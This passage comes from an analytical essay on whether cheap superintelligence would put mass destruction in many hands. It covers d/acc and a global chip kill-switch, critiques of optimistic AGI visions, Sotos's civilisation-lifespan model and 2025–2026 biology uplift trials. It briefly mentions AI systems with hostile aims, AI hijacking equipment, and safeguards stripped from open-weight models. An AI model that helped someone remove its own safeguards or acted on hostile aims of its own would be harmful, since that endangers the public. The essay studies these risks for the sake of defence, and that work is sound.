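D/acc includes some global governance. The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only a few years away, which would leave too little time to build the defences. In reply, he proposed making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. If he became convinced liability was too weak, he would add a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

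In one version, each industrial AI chip would contain a component that shuts the chip down unless it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would authorise every chip in the world or none, so no government could exempt its own army. Consumer laptops would not have the component.

Any one of those bodies could therefore halt most advanced AI in every country, including the United States and China. That is strong global governance, though with a narrow purpose. Buterin mainly objects to a permanent protector with general powers and to watching everybody. He calls the switch a stopgap because, like the controls in Plan A, it would weaken as computers improved. He expects a laptop to match today's supercomputers in about five years, after which his world would depend on its defences.

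### Coceleration

Nielsen accepts more of the danger than Buterin does. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024), he asks whether anyone will discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure by which an ordinary person or small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. He expects that people will find such recipes if science continues under its present institutions, and that they would find them sooner with superintelligence. This troubled him so much that he considered giving up technical work and becoming an anti-AI activist.

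Nielsen's alternative to stagnation is "coceleration", in which society speeds up its supply of safety along with its science and technology. This is possible because, as he argued in his earlier notes, an invention's danger depends partly on its surroundings. The order of invention also matters, as when a missile shield is invented before the missiles. He allows that there may be no defence against some recipes, in which case he thinks the only protection would be to suppress the science that leads to them.

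Nielsen also warns against treating obedient AI as safe. The Foresight Institute's second scenario, published alongside its d/acc one, is built around powerful but controllable AI tools. Such tools would lower the risk that an AI acts against everyone's wishes. But he points out that an extremely powerful system that obeyed its user perfectly could do enormous damage for a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

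Coceleration depends on somebody paying for safety. A shop that cleans its air protects its customers and everyone they would have infected, but those other people don't pay the shop, so shops will buy too few filters. Buterin sees the same difficulty in d/acc, since businesses often make money from the kind of central control he wants to avoid. He has designed a method called deep funding, in which jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a result. AI models extend those judgements to thousands of other projects, and the answers determine how to divide the money. Deep funding might help spend a budget well, but someone still has to provide the money.

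Buterin suggests holding owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to carry out a catastrophe, which would give every laboratory and data centre a reason to improve its security. The incentive is weaker for the worst disasters, because no owner could pay for a billion deaths and there might be no survivors to compensate. Fire safety, Nielsen's earlier example, relies on building rules as well as lawsuits. A future built on defences for everyone may likewise need substantial government, including compulsory standards and taxes in nearly every country, though it would be far less intrusive than a freedom tag.

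### Abundance and the people it can't persuade

Another hope is that AI will make everyone so rich that they have a lot to lose by fighting and little to gain from a larger share. AI agents could also make it very easy to find bargains, negotiate them and check that both sides keep their word. If defences are also strong enough that robbing a peaceful neighbour rarely succeeds, cooperation could last without a world government to impose it.

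This argument assumes that extra wealth matters less to people as they get richer. Suppose a ruler with 100 units of wealth can start a war that offers a 60 per cent chance of ending up with 200 and a 40 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. A ruler who values every unit equally will fight, since the average result is 120. If satisfaction grows only with the square root of wealth, peace gives a satisfaction of 10 and war an average of about 8.5, so the ruler keeps the peace.

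The second ruler would make the same choice with 1 unit at stake instead of 100, so the peace here comes from caution, not abundance. Abundance helps if people become so comfortable that they hardly want more, or if a war would interrupt growth that benefits everybody. It helps less when the dispute is over status or a holy city, which growth cannot multiply. It also does little to stop the two frightened governments in "safe first strike" from attacking to avoid losing what they have. The years just before abundance arrives could be especially dangerous if governments scramble for the best position while they still can.

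Abundance does least to deter people who don't want wealth. It might satisfy an extortionist, but not someone who acts from delusion or wants humanity to end. If prosperity changed the minds of 99% of the 8,000 willing attackers in Bostrom's estimate, 80 would remain, and one would be enough to release a pathogen that can kill billions.

### The layer that no one can leave

In a liberal pluralist future, communities live by their own values and nobody may impose a way of life on anyone else. One could be strictly religious, another could ban machines, and a third could consist of people who have merged with AI. Everyone has the right to leave, so a community that treats its members badly will lose them. This right gives people much of the protection that a shared morality would otherwise have to provide.

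But someone has to protect people's freedom to leave their communities. If a powerful community locks its members in, the others need a court or alliance that can overrule it and enforce the ruling. No community can be allowed to opt out of that enforcer's authority, or the worst ones would do so first. States play this role today when a church or family holds people against their will. After AGI the job would be harder, because some communities might have far more capable AI than others, and the enforcer would have to be stronger than any of them.

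The right to leave also does not protect people from mass destruction. They can leave a community that bans music, but they cannot escape a worldwide epidemic by moving. If there were 10,000 communities and 99.9 per cent of them reliably stopped their members from making pathogens, ten would not. An enforcer that waited until the harm crossed a border would act too late. To act in time, it would have to know what happened inside laboratories whose owners wanted privacy, which is preventive policing, and enter them without the community's consent, which is global governance.

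Tegmark's benevolent dictator is an extreme version of such an enforcer, since people can leave a sector but can't escape the AI's rule. A milder enforcer could limit itself to ensuring that people can leave their communities and stopping anyone from making weapons of mass destruction. Communities would decide matters of marriage, worship, work and schooling themselves. Inspectors would still need to visit every community that had the means to make such weapons, including those whose founders wanted to avoid inspection.

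## Futures that never face the choice

Inspections that can reach any laboratory are hard to fit into a hopeful story, and many writers leave them out. Several widely read accounts of life after AGI include neither preventive policing nor strong global governance, and their writers don't argue, as Buterin does, that defence can replace these measures.

These writers avoid the problem in different ways. Some openly assume that somebody has solved it, without making any claim about how hard it is. Some begin after the dangerous period, which leaves out the years when the risk was highest. Others deny the danger, usually by suggesting that wealth, property law or people's ability to adapt will take care of it, a claim that may be false.

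### "If everything goes right"

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay that proposed an entente of democracies, clearly stipulates a good outcome by sketching a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". Amodei thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. People would eliminate most cancers and could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease.

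Amodei promises cures only for "natural" diseases, but in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, people make the pathogen themselves. The tools that let researchers eradicate malaria would presumably also help someone design a new disease, so Amodei's world needs a protection he leaves out.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes his earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had reached adulthood, "where the risks had been addressed".

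### Starting after the danger

Bostrom's own book *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (2024) asks what people would live for if machines did everything better than they could. He too openly stipulates that humanity has built superintelligence safely and governed it well, but the book belongs here because it begins at "technological maturity", when people have developed more or less every important capability that physics allows. In terms of his urn, they have already drawn nearly all the balls, including any black ones, and survived.

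In such a world no new invention can catch people unprepared. But people still know how to make every weapon, so something must keep those weapons from being used for as long as the utopia lasts. Bostrom had published the vulnerable world hypothesis five years earlier, so he almost certainly knew of this problem, but he set it aside to ask another question.

A story set after the most dangerous period can leave out most of the risk. Suppose the chance of devastation is 5 per cent a year for fifteen years, while weapons are ahead of defences, and one in 10,000 a year after that. A civilisation has about a 46 per cent chance of surviving the fifteen years and, if it does, a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next century. A writer who sets a book in that century can truthfully describe a very safe world, even though more than half of such civilisations would never reach it.

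In a long EA Forum essay on the benefits of AI, Rudolf and Florence go from energy and economic growth to a post-scarcity world in a single sentence. They write "Now say we've had a leap in innovation", add that the world has also reached post-scarcity, and ask what people would do all day. For evidence they look at groups who already had more than they needed, including the Victorian upper class, successful startup founders in San Francisco and people who go to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. These are reasonable examples of how people use leisure, but all of these groups lived in states with police and armies, so they don't show how a world of leisure would protect itself.

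The same essay does suggest how AI might prevent wars. Two countries in a dispute could have their AIs simulate the war many times, agree on who would win and negotiate a settlement on that basis. This could work where governments fight because each expects to win. It would fail in "safe first strike", where an accurate simulation would show both governments that whoever attacks first wins, giving each a better-founded reason to attack. The essay adds that the countries would need some way to enforce the settlement, which is the hard part of global governance.

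### Learning from mistakes

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman argues that the transition to superintelligence has already begun and has so far been much less strange than people expected. Once developers have solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what people collectively want, he wants to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country have too much of it.

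Altman grants that some things will go badly wrong, but thinks people will cope because "society is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". This is a mild form of denial, because he assumes that people can recover from every disaster.

The assumption is sound for many disasters. Suppose a new technology initially causes an average of one disaster a year, and people learn enough from each disaster to halve the rate. The average waits are then 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 years, so people suffer about six disasters in the first century instead of a hundred. If each kills 10,000 people, the century's toll is about 60,000, and society has adapted well. If the first one kills two billion, civilisation is devastated before anyone can learn from it. Altman's optimism therefore depends on there being no black ball of that size, or on preventing it by some means other than learning from past disasters.

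He does leave room for a safeguard. He wants users to have a lot of freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on", and a ban on designing pathogens could be one of those bounds. He doesn't say who would enforce the ban against someone determined to break it, or what would happen if a country chose looser bounds.

Two of the outcomes in Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* also rely on ordinary institutions. In one, the "libertarian utopia", people, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live together peacefully because they respect one another's property. Some parts of the Earth belong to machines, some are mixed, and some are for humans only. Property rights don't prevent someone from releasing a plague, however. The prospect of paying damages afterwards would do little to deter an attacker who expects to die, and a human-only zone can keep out robots more easily than a virus. Tegmark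 himself doubts that the arrangement would last, but his reason is that superintelligences might have no need to respect the property of much weaker beings.

The "egalitarian utopia" looks similar only in his summary, where he credits the peace to the abolition of property and a guaranteed income. The society's Vertebrane implants can also stop a crime before it happens, but someone who read only the summary would think people had stopped attacking one another because they were comfortable.

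### Fourteen questions about 2045

The Future of Life Institute's large 2022 worldbuilding contest asked people to write detailed, hopeful futures. Its rules required a 2045 with AGI, a balance among the great powers and no global catastrophe, which seems to make avoiding catastrophe a premise of every entry.

The Future of Life Institute's launch announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, explains in an edit dated 21 January 2022 that the organisers fixed the good outcome so that entrants would concentrate on how people might reach it. The organisers also made it difficult to skip the dangerous years by requiring each team to write a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events a year, and by disqualifying any team that covered fewer than ten years.

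Each team also answered 14 questions, including how the world had kept AGI safe and under control, how it had avoided arms races and wars, and whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest. None was directly about how the world stopped a small group from using the technology to kill millions. Teams could most naturally have explained that when answering a question about changes in how countries govern new technologies, but they had fewer than 250 words for it. A team could therefore answer all 14 questions well without mentioning the apocalyptic residual.

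Three of the winning worlds show what entrants did with this freedom.

In **To Light**, which won Mako Yass first prize, researchers learn to read what an AI system predicts will happen. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine a World*, the host gives the example of a team that finds a new system predicts human extinction within 50 years of its release. Yass hopes such a shock would lead to a global alliance to build safe AI. The alliance succeeds, and the AI, whose goals match people's, hands control back to them.

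So Yass accepts strong global governance, at least for AI, and imagines fear leading to it. Protection against private attackers is less obvious in this future, but there is some. Drones shaped like doves distribute Brightmoss, a living medicine that wipes out most human diseases and might well protect people against an engineered one. Some people refuse it and live in simpler communities, where they would presumably remain exposed. Yass thinks a good future must leave room for them.

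People in this world can also print out a clear description of their deepest wishes. The interview presents this as a way to help people understand one another and reach agreements. It would also be a powerful tool for the police. A freedom tag records only what people do, but these descriptions could identify somebody who wanted to end the world before that person began preparing to do it. If the authorities made everybody produce them, they could deal with the apocalyptic residual, but the world would be a much less pleasant place to live.

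**Better government.** In *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* (Wagner 2022), competition between countries produces much better political institutions, which then recognise the danger of misaligned AI and cooperate to deal with it. The turning point is the Flash Crash War of 2038, when American and Chinese military AIs respond to each other's manoeuvres in the South China Sea until, for about a day, each country believes the other is invading. Two years later the powers sign the Delhi Accords, which merge the leading AI projects into one international programme, control the supply of chips and suppress advanced research elsewhere.

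By 2045 companies and individuals can use nearly human-level AI over the internet, while the hardware and code stay locked away. This would give the operators a chance to refuse to help someone make a pathogen, much as the monitored data centres do in Plan A. Of the three worlds, this one has the most recognisable means of containing misuse, though the restrictions are meant to keep AI itself under control.

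Its new institutions may be weaker against rare catastrophes than they look. The American Congress chooses a weighted index of goals such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP, and traders bet on whether each proposed law would raise or lower it. Laws with good forecasts pass automatically if they respect basic rights. Such a market could be very good at judging a tax reform, but its prices would tend to understate the risk that matters most here, that a law will end civilisation, because a trader who bet correctly on that outcome could not collect the winnings.

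**Core Central.** A team of seven Cambridge researchers shared second prize for imagining a world with a single AGI. Two of them, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, explained it to the Future of Life Institute. Much of the system's processing happens in branches that serve different countries, communities and tasks. By 2043 every government has built it into its administration, because countries that adopt it become visibly better off. By 2045 people are about to vote on merging into one world state. An organisation with 10,000 human staff, helped by parts of the AI, watches for branches that go wrong, and the central system can remove them.

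This world also collects an enormous amount of data about people, but the interview suggests that it has not accepted preventive policing. The two researchers assumed that people could opt out and that the system would anonymise the data, for instance through differential privacy. That method adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell from the results whether they include a particular person.

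The same noise would hide a plotter. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. If an alarm based on the noisy statistics would go off by mistake 1% of the time, adding one plotter's data could raise that to at most about 1.1%, or about 2.7% at ε = 1. Police need an alarm that nearly always responds to one dangerous person, and differential privacy is designed to prevent that.

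The AI could look at the original data instead, but people's privacy would then depend on its restraint. A plotter could also opt out. The data would help the AI run a health service or plan a city, and might reveal an outbreak early, but detecting an outbreak is different from catching the person who started it.

All three winners put the most advanced AI under some form of international or global control, despite a rule that kept the great powers in balance. But their authors worked hardest on the dangers the organisers had asked about, rogue AI and war. Other finalists took different routes. *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, by Wagner, describes one in which people keep AGI at a distance while narrower AI remakes the world. In Hall of Mirrors, a third-prize winner, the structures of power have eroded. Its author was the entrant who called humanity's survival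 "extremely contrived".

### Playing on easy mode

As soon as the contest opened, several readers doubted that the great powers could still be in balance five years after AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, raised a more general objection in the comments below the Future of Life Institute's announcement. He argued that a good 2045 depends partly on facts nobody can change, such as how hard it is to align an AI, and that entrants who needed a happy ending would assume all of these facts were favorable.

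He compared this with asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about Covid. They would have imagined a less infectious virus, better masks and a public that followed every rule. A government that based its plans on those stories would have planned badly. He thought stories could fairly rely on very difficult actions, because people could at least attempt them, but that relying on convenient facts was cheating.

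An optimistic future quickly becomes less likely as it depends on more convenient facts. If it needs four, each independent and with a one-in-three chance of being true, only one world in 81 has all four. Policies that work in that world may fail in the other 80.

One of the organisers agreed that stories were more useful when things turned out well through people's choices rather than luck. Wagner admitted later in the discussion that his own story also made things too easy, because it made the spread of better institutions look effortless. But he thought this was a smaller fault, because he hoped the story would inspire people to do the work.

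Kokotajlo's distinction is useful for judging scenarios that leave out mass destruction. If a scenario is safe because engineered plagues turned out not to spread, it relies on a convenient fact that readers can't act on. A scenario in which every country agreed to inspect its laboratories may be less likely, but it describes something that people could try.

### Amodei's second essay

In a 2026 essay, Amodei writes about the part he had left out. He asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. The country can take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about. One worry is that the geniuses have hostile aims of their own. Another is that they follow instructions like mercenaries, and that terrorists get hold of some of them.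 A third is that a dictator or a company uses them to dominate the world.

In his second essay, Amodei repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI word for word. The AI that cures cancer in the first essay is therefore the same AI that a terrorist might use in the second. Only his assumptions about the people who use it have changed.

The second essay proposes safeguards that the first lacks. To guard against biological terrorism, Amodei wants AI companies to stop their models from helping people make weapons, DNA synthesis laboratories to screen their orders, and governments to invest in defences such as cleaner air and faster vaccines. He also argues why the ability and the motive to destroy have rarely gone together, which bears on how many people cheap superintelligence would make dangerous.

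He believes governments will have to impose some rules on everybody, but wants them to intervene "as surgically as possible", because rules can backfire and coerce people who may turn out to be right. For now he recommends limited rules while people find out whether the evidence supports stronger ones, though he sees a decent chance that much more significant action will eventually be necessary.

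Together, the two essays describe a future that relies on controlled access and defence, with a coalition of democracies as its main form of global governance. It includes some policing of laboratories and AI systems but no freedom tags. This answers the hypothesis and places Amodei somewhere between those who would accept Bostrom's remedies and those, like Buterin, who would spread protection as widely as possible.

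The weak point of Amodei's approach is timing. He would wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger before accepting drastic measures, whereas Bostrom fears that such evidence may come only days before the catastrophe, or with the catastrophe itself. Waiting looks riskier if AI thinks as fast as Amodei expects. In the two years a parliament might take to pass a law, his AI "geniuses" could do twenty years' worth of thinking, and any terrorist with access to some of them would benefit too. But the geniuses could also spend that time on vaccines. And a government that acted on weak evidence might build something dangerous and hard to dismantle. Amodei's approach works if the first clear warning is a near miss or a small attack.

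### What a picture of the goal may leave out

Hopeful writers have a good defence against much of this criticism. They can describe a good future without planning how to reach it, and if they tried to settle every danger first, they would never get to describing it. The Future of Life Institute wrote of its contest that "worldbuilding is not prediction". It wanted the contest to counter the overwhelmingly dystopian futures in the media and give people something to steer towards. One of the contest's organisers also defended keeping most of the world of 2045 familiar, on the principle of changing one thing at a time. Amodei wrote his first essay for a similar reason, because he felt people needed something inspiring to fight for.

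Rudolf and Florence add that gloom can cause harm because AI systems learn from what people write about AI, so endless stories of AI catastrophe might make one slightly more likely. They mention that the risks go as far as human extinction but don't argue the point in depth, since their subject is the upside.

The defence is weaker for the years before such a future arrives. Most hopeful visions include little about how people get through a period in which AI is already very powerful, institutions haven't caught up, and nobody knows who will end up in charge. Those are the years that people alive now can influence. A reader inspired by a vision that leaves them out has a goal but doesn't know how to start working towards it. One critic of the contest, who posted as Czynski, went further and argued that it is harmful to choose real projects on the strength of fiction. This seems too strong,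 since people who start ambitious companies also begin with an unlikely story about success, though their story usually includes the steps for getting there.

How much an omission matters also depends on how much adding the missing part would change the imagined future. *Deep Utopia* would barely change. If Bostrom added a discreet system that stopped people from building weapons, its inhabitants would still have to find something to live for. *Machines of Loving Grace* would change a little more. If only licensed laboratories could use the best AI for biology, cures might arrive later and fewer people could work on them, but patients would still recover.

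In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman mainly promises everybody cheap superintelligence and a lot of freedom in using it. Almost any safeguard against mass destruction would restrict one or the other. Such safeguards would also restrict the freedom in Tegmark's libertarian utopia, where being left alone is most of the attraction. Readers can't tell whether either world is worth wanting without knowing how much of that freedom would be left.

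## Would cheap superintelligence put mass destruction in many hands?

People would have to give up some of that freedom only if cheap superintelligence would let many of them cause mass destruction. Because nobody has built a superintelligence, the evidence is limited to arguments about what science may still discover, a mathematical model, and a growing number of experiments with current AI, most of them about biology.

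### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen says that nobody today knows of a recipe for ruin, his term for a cheap and simple way for a small group to do catastrophic damage. He expects people to find some because similar discoveries have surprised people before. Someone who had never heard of nuclear weapons would think it impossible to destroy a city by bringing together two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off, although he had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well.

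Some recipes might be what Nielsen calls dominant, meaning extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what other technologies people have. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He takes more seriously the possibility of self-replicating material that spreads across the planet. He says something like this has happened twice, when life began and when oxygen first filled the atmosphere. Buterin's d/acc would fail against a dominant recipe, however quickly people built defences.

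Nielsen admits that his claim is an intuition, and that physicists and chemists seem to share it more than economists do. He doubts that anyone could give the usual kind of proof, because a person who can describe a route to catastrophe in detail has shown that finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, and a person who knows a real one has good reason to keep quiet. Both points are fair, but they also make his claim very hard to refute. The essay offers little to persuade a reader who doesn't share the intuition.

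Nielsen argues more fully for the claim that superintelligence would bring such discoveries forward. The usual objection is that science also depends on observations, which can take many years, so even a large number of superhumanly intelligent AIs might help surprisingly little. He accepts that some bottlenecks would remain and new ones would appear, but expects superintelligence to remove many of today's, for example by having robots gather data faster and on a larger scale than people can. This could happen without the AI escaping control, since an obedient one would speed up discoveries in the same way for whoever directed it.

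### Ability without the training

In his 2026 essay, Amodei starts with weapons that people already understand. He argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, which seldom occur in the same person. Someone who can make a biological weapon today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable and disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually can't finish a long and difficult project. Amodei fears that "a genius in everyone's pocket" would give the loner the scientist's ability without the scientist's temperament.

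Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 200,000 people have the necessary skill, and one in ten million of them wants to use it for mass murder. The expected number of people both able and willing is 0.02. If AI gave the skill to all eight billion people, and one in a million of them were willing, that number would be 8,000. The number of skilled people would grow 40,000-fold, but the number both able and willing would grow 400,000-fold, because the newly skilled are more likely to be willing.

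There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who worked in American biodefence, seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability. If he is right, the difficulty of using such agents has protected the world even from unusually capable attackers, and AI could reduce that difficulty.

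Amodei would bet against an attack as soon as it becomes widely possible, but over a few years and millions of people he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with deaths potentially in the millions or more. A few million deaths would be horrific but still less than 1 per cent of the 1.2 billion in Bostrom's definition of devastation. Amodei discusses mirror life, which features in *AI 2027*, as a possible threat on that scale. A 2024 scientific report concluded that people could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. He thinks an AI far more capable than today's might work out how to make them much sooner and help somebody do it. He stresses that scientists are very uncertain about whether anyone could make such an organism and what it would do.

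### Sotos's model

Sotos's model quantifies this worry. He built it to study how long civilisations, on Earth and elsewhere, survive once many people have the technology to end them. As before, E is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P is the yearly chance that each of them does. The model estimates L, the average lifespan of a civilisation.

When E and P are constant and P is small, the yearly risk is about E × P. Something that faces the same risk every year lasts, on average, for one divided by that risk. A machine with a one-in-ten chance of breaking each year lasts about ten years. For civilisations, this gives a ceiling:

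L < 1 ÷ (E × P)

Other causes of collapse could only shorten the time. The table gives the median, about 0.7 times the ceiling, for several values of E and P. Sotos uses the first three values of E, and the last is for a case where everybody on Earth has the ability.

| People able to end civilisation | Each has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million | Each has a yearly chance of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
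| 10,000 | 700 years | 70,000 years |
| 180,000 | 39 years | 3,900 years |
| 1 million | 7 years | 700 years |
| 8 billion | 8 hours | 1 month |

Few civilisations would last far beyond the median lifetime. If a million people could each destroy their civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so every year, which Sotos considers optimistic, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would survive for 56,000 years. The visible universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, so he suggests that biotechnology may be why it looks empty.

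The inputs are much weaker than the mathematics. To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, in August 2017 for articles on genetic techniques from the eight years ending in 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which nearly 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. He then supposed that a few innovations could quickly give 10,000 people the means to end civilisation. That figure is a judgement. His definition of E requires being able to make a weapon, spread it and get past every defence, which is very different from writing about genetic techniques. By that definition, he put E at about two when he wrote, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia.

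P is not based on any data, and history is only weak evidence about it. If 180,000 people had been able to end civilisation since his search, each with a one in ten million chance of doing so per year, civilisation would still have had an 85 per cent chance of surviving the nine years to 2026.

Sotos also suggests that his survival times are a best case, because a few unusually dangerous people would make matters worse. That is correct where people differ from one another, but uncertainty about P makes survival more likely than the average P implies. Suppose that E is 10,000 and that P is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The average is about one in 200,000, which would give a civilisation less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving a century. Its overall chance is about 50 per cent, because it would almost certainly survive if P were the lower value.

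The model can be used to estimate how restrained people would have to be if access were wide, though not to predict when civilisation will end. If eight billion people were able to destroy civilisation, each would need a yearly chance of doing so below about one in 12 trillion for civilisation to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. No plausible improvement in people's characters would achieve that, so the dispute is mostly about E, the number of people with the ability, and whether AI is raising it.

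### What happens when beginners try

The largest laboratory trial comes from the research group Active Site. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off.

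Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

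So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements from the same period suggested that AI might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The pooled estimate is compatible with a doubling, but not easily with a tripling.

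Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This helped cause the poor results, which might otherwise be attributed to beginners' lack of manual skill, something no chatbot can give them. In one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people with AI had chosen the right materials and that only 12 of them, or 21 per cent, had then succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the manual part may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, although the people who chose correctly may also have been better than the rest at laboratory work.

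According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The 2025 trial is therefore less reassuring, but it would take another trial to measure how much the better advice would help beginners.

AI makes a much bigger difference when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that experts had tried, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so a more skilful user could probably have got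 more out of them.

Writing a whole plan is harder than answering separate questions. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon tested planning with 527 people who had little or no training in the relevant science. Some participants planned an attack with only the internet, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some began without the model and then used it to revise their plans. Experts marked the plans without knowing who had used the model. A gain counted as a material improvement only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the marking scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

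Among the 139 people who worked on biology, those with the model did not produce materially better plans than those without it. The experts rated 19 per cent of the AI-assisted biological plans as having expert-level instructions, but their lowest average estimate of such a plan's chance of achieving its goal of at least 100 casualties was 2.6 per cent. The model did help materially with plans involving radioactive material. Amazon then changed the model, and in a second test it no longer crossed the threshold. The tests assessed only written plans, which nobody carried out, and even a successful one would have fallen far short of devastating civilisation.

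People with some scientific training may be more important to watch than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The worrying cases found so far fit this pattern. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used its chatbot Claude for risky biology, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the users were scientists.

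The newest models are also better than those in the 2025 trials. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts whose talent limits the development of new weapons. A superintelligence would by definition be better than those experts. Ellison, Lee and colleagues find progress in that direction in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026). Many of the standard tests are no longer informative, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers consider relevant to real risks.

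### From the best laboratory to everybody else

A capability must spread beyond a few companies before it can put mass destruction in many hands. How soon it spreads depends on its price, how soon other developers match it, and whether its makers restrict it.

The price of using AI is falling quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a June price of $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $50 per million of output. By November the company was charging $8 and $40 for a better version, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That drop of a fifth in five months understates the change, because much cheaper models come to match the abilities of older ones. If the cost of a given ability fell tenfold a year, a task that takes $1 million of AI use today would take $1,000 in three years. At that rate, a small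 cult might be able to afford a superintelligence within a few years of it being affordable only to governments.

Restricted versions slow this down. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. The safeguards also hinder honest users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work such as virology that could be used for good or harm.

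Restrictions on one company's model keep a capability scarce only until someone else releases an equally capable model without those restrictions. The most likely source is an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. How long the restrictions work therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If the lag in biology were a year, a dangerous capability would be freely available a year after a closed model first had it, regardless of that model's safeguards.

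Developers also assess new models by comparing them with one another's. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model would give a beginner more help than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Nobody carried out the plans, and the trial was too small for a statistically significant result. The comparison is a sensible way to find out how much risk a single release adds, and Reflection treated it as only one consideration. But it would be dangerous as a general rule for approving releases. If each new model helped attackers 10 per cent more than the one before, ten releases would multiply the help by about 2.6, even though each developer had added little.

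Specialised tools could also spread if general AI agents can rebuild them. Some developers of biological AI withhold part of what others would need to copy their work, in some cases to prevent misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes an evaluation of whether agents can re-create such tools from the limited information available. The institute expects agents to get better at this. Withholding information would then protect little, because anyone with a good enough agent could rebuild the tool.

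### The obstacles that remain

The simplest reason for doubt is that nobody knows of a recipe for ruin. Superintelligence would weaken this reason more than any other, because it would be good at discovering what people haven't. But it could find such a recipe only if one is physically possible, and nobody knows whether one is.

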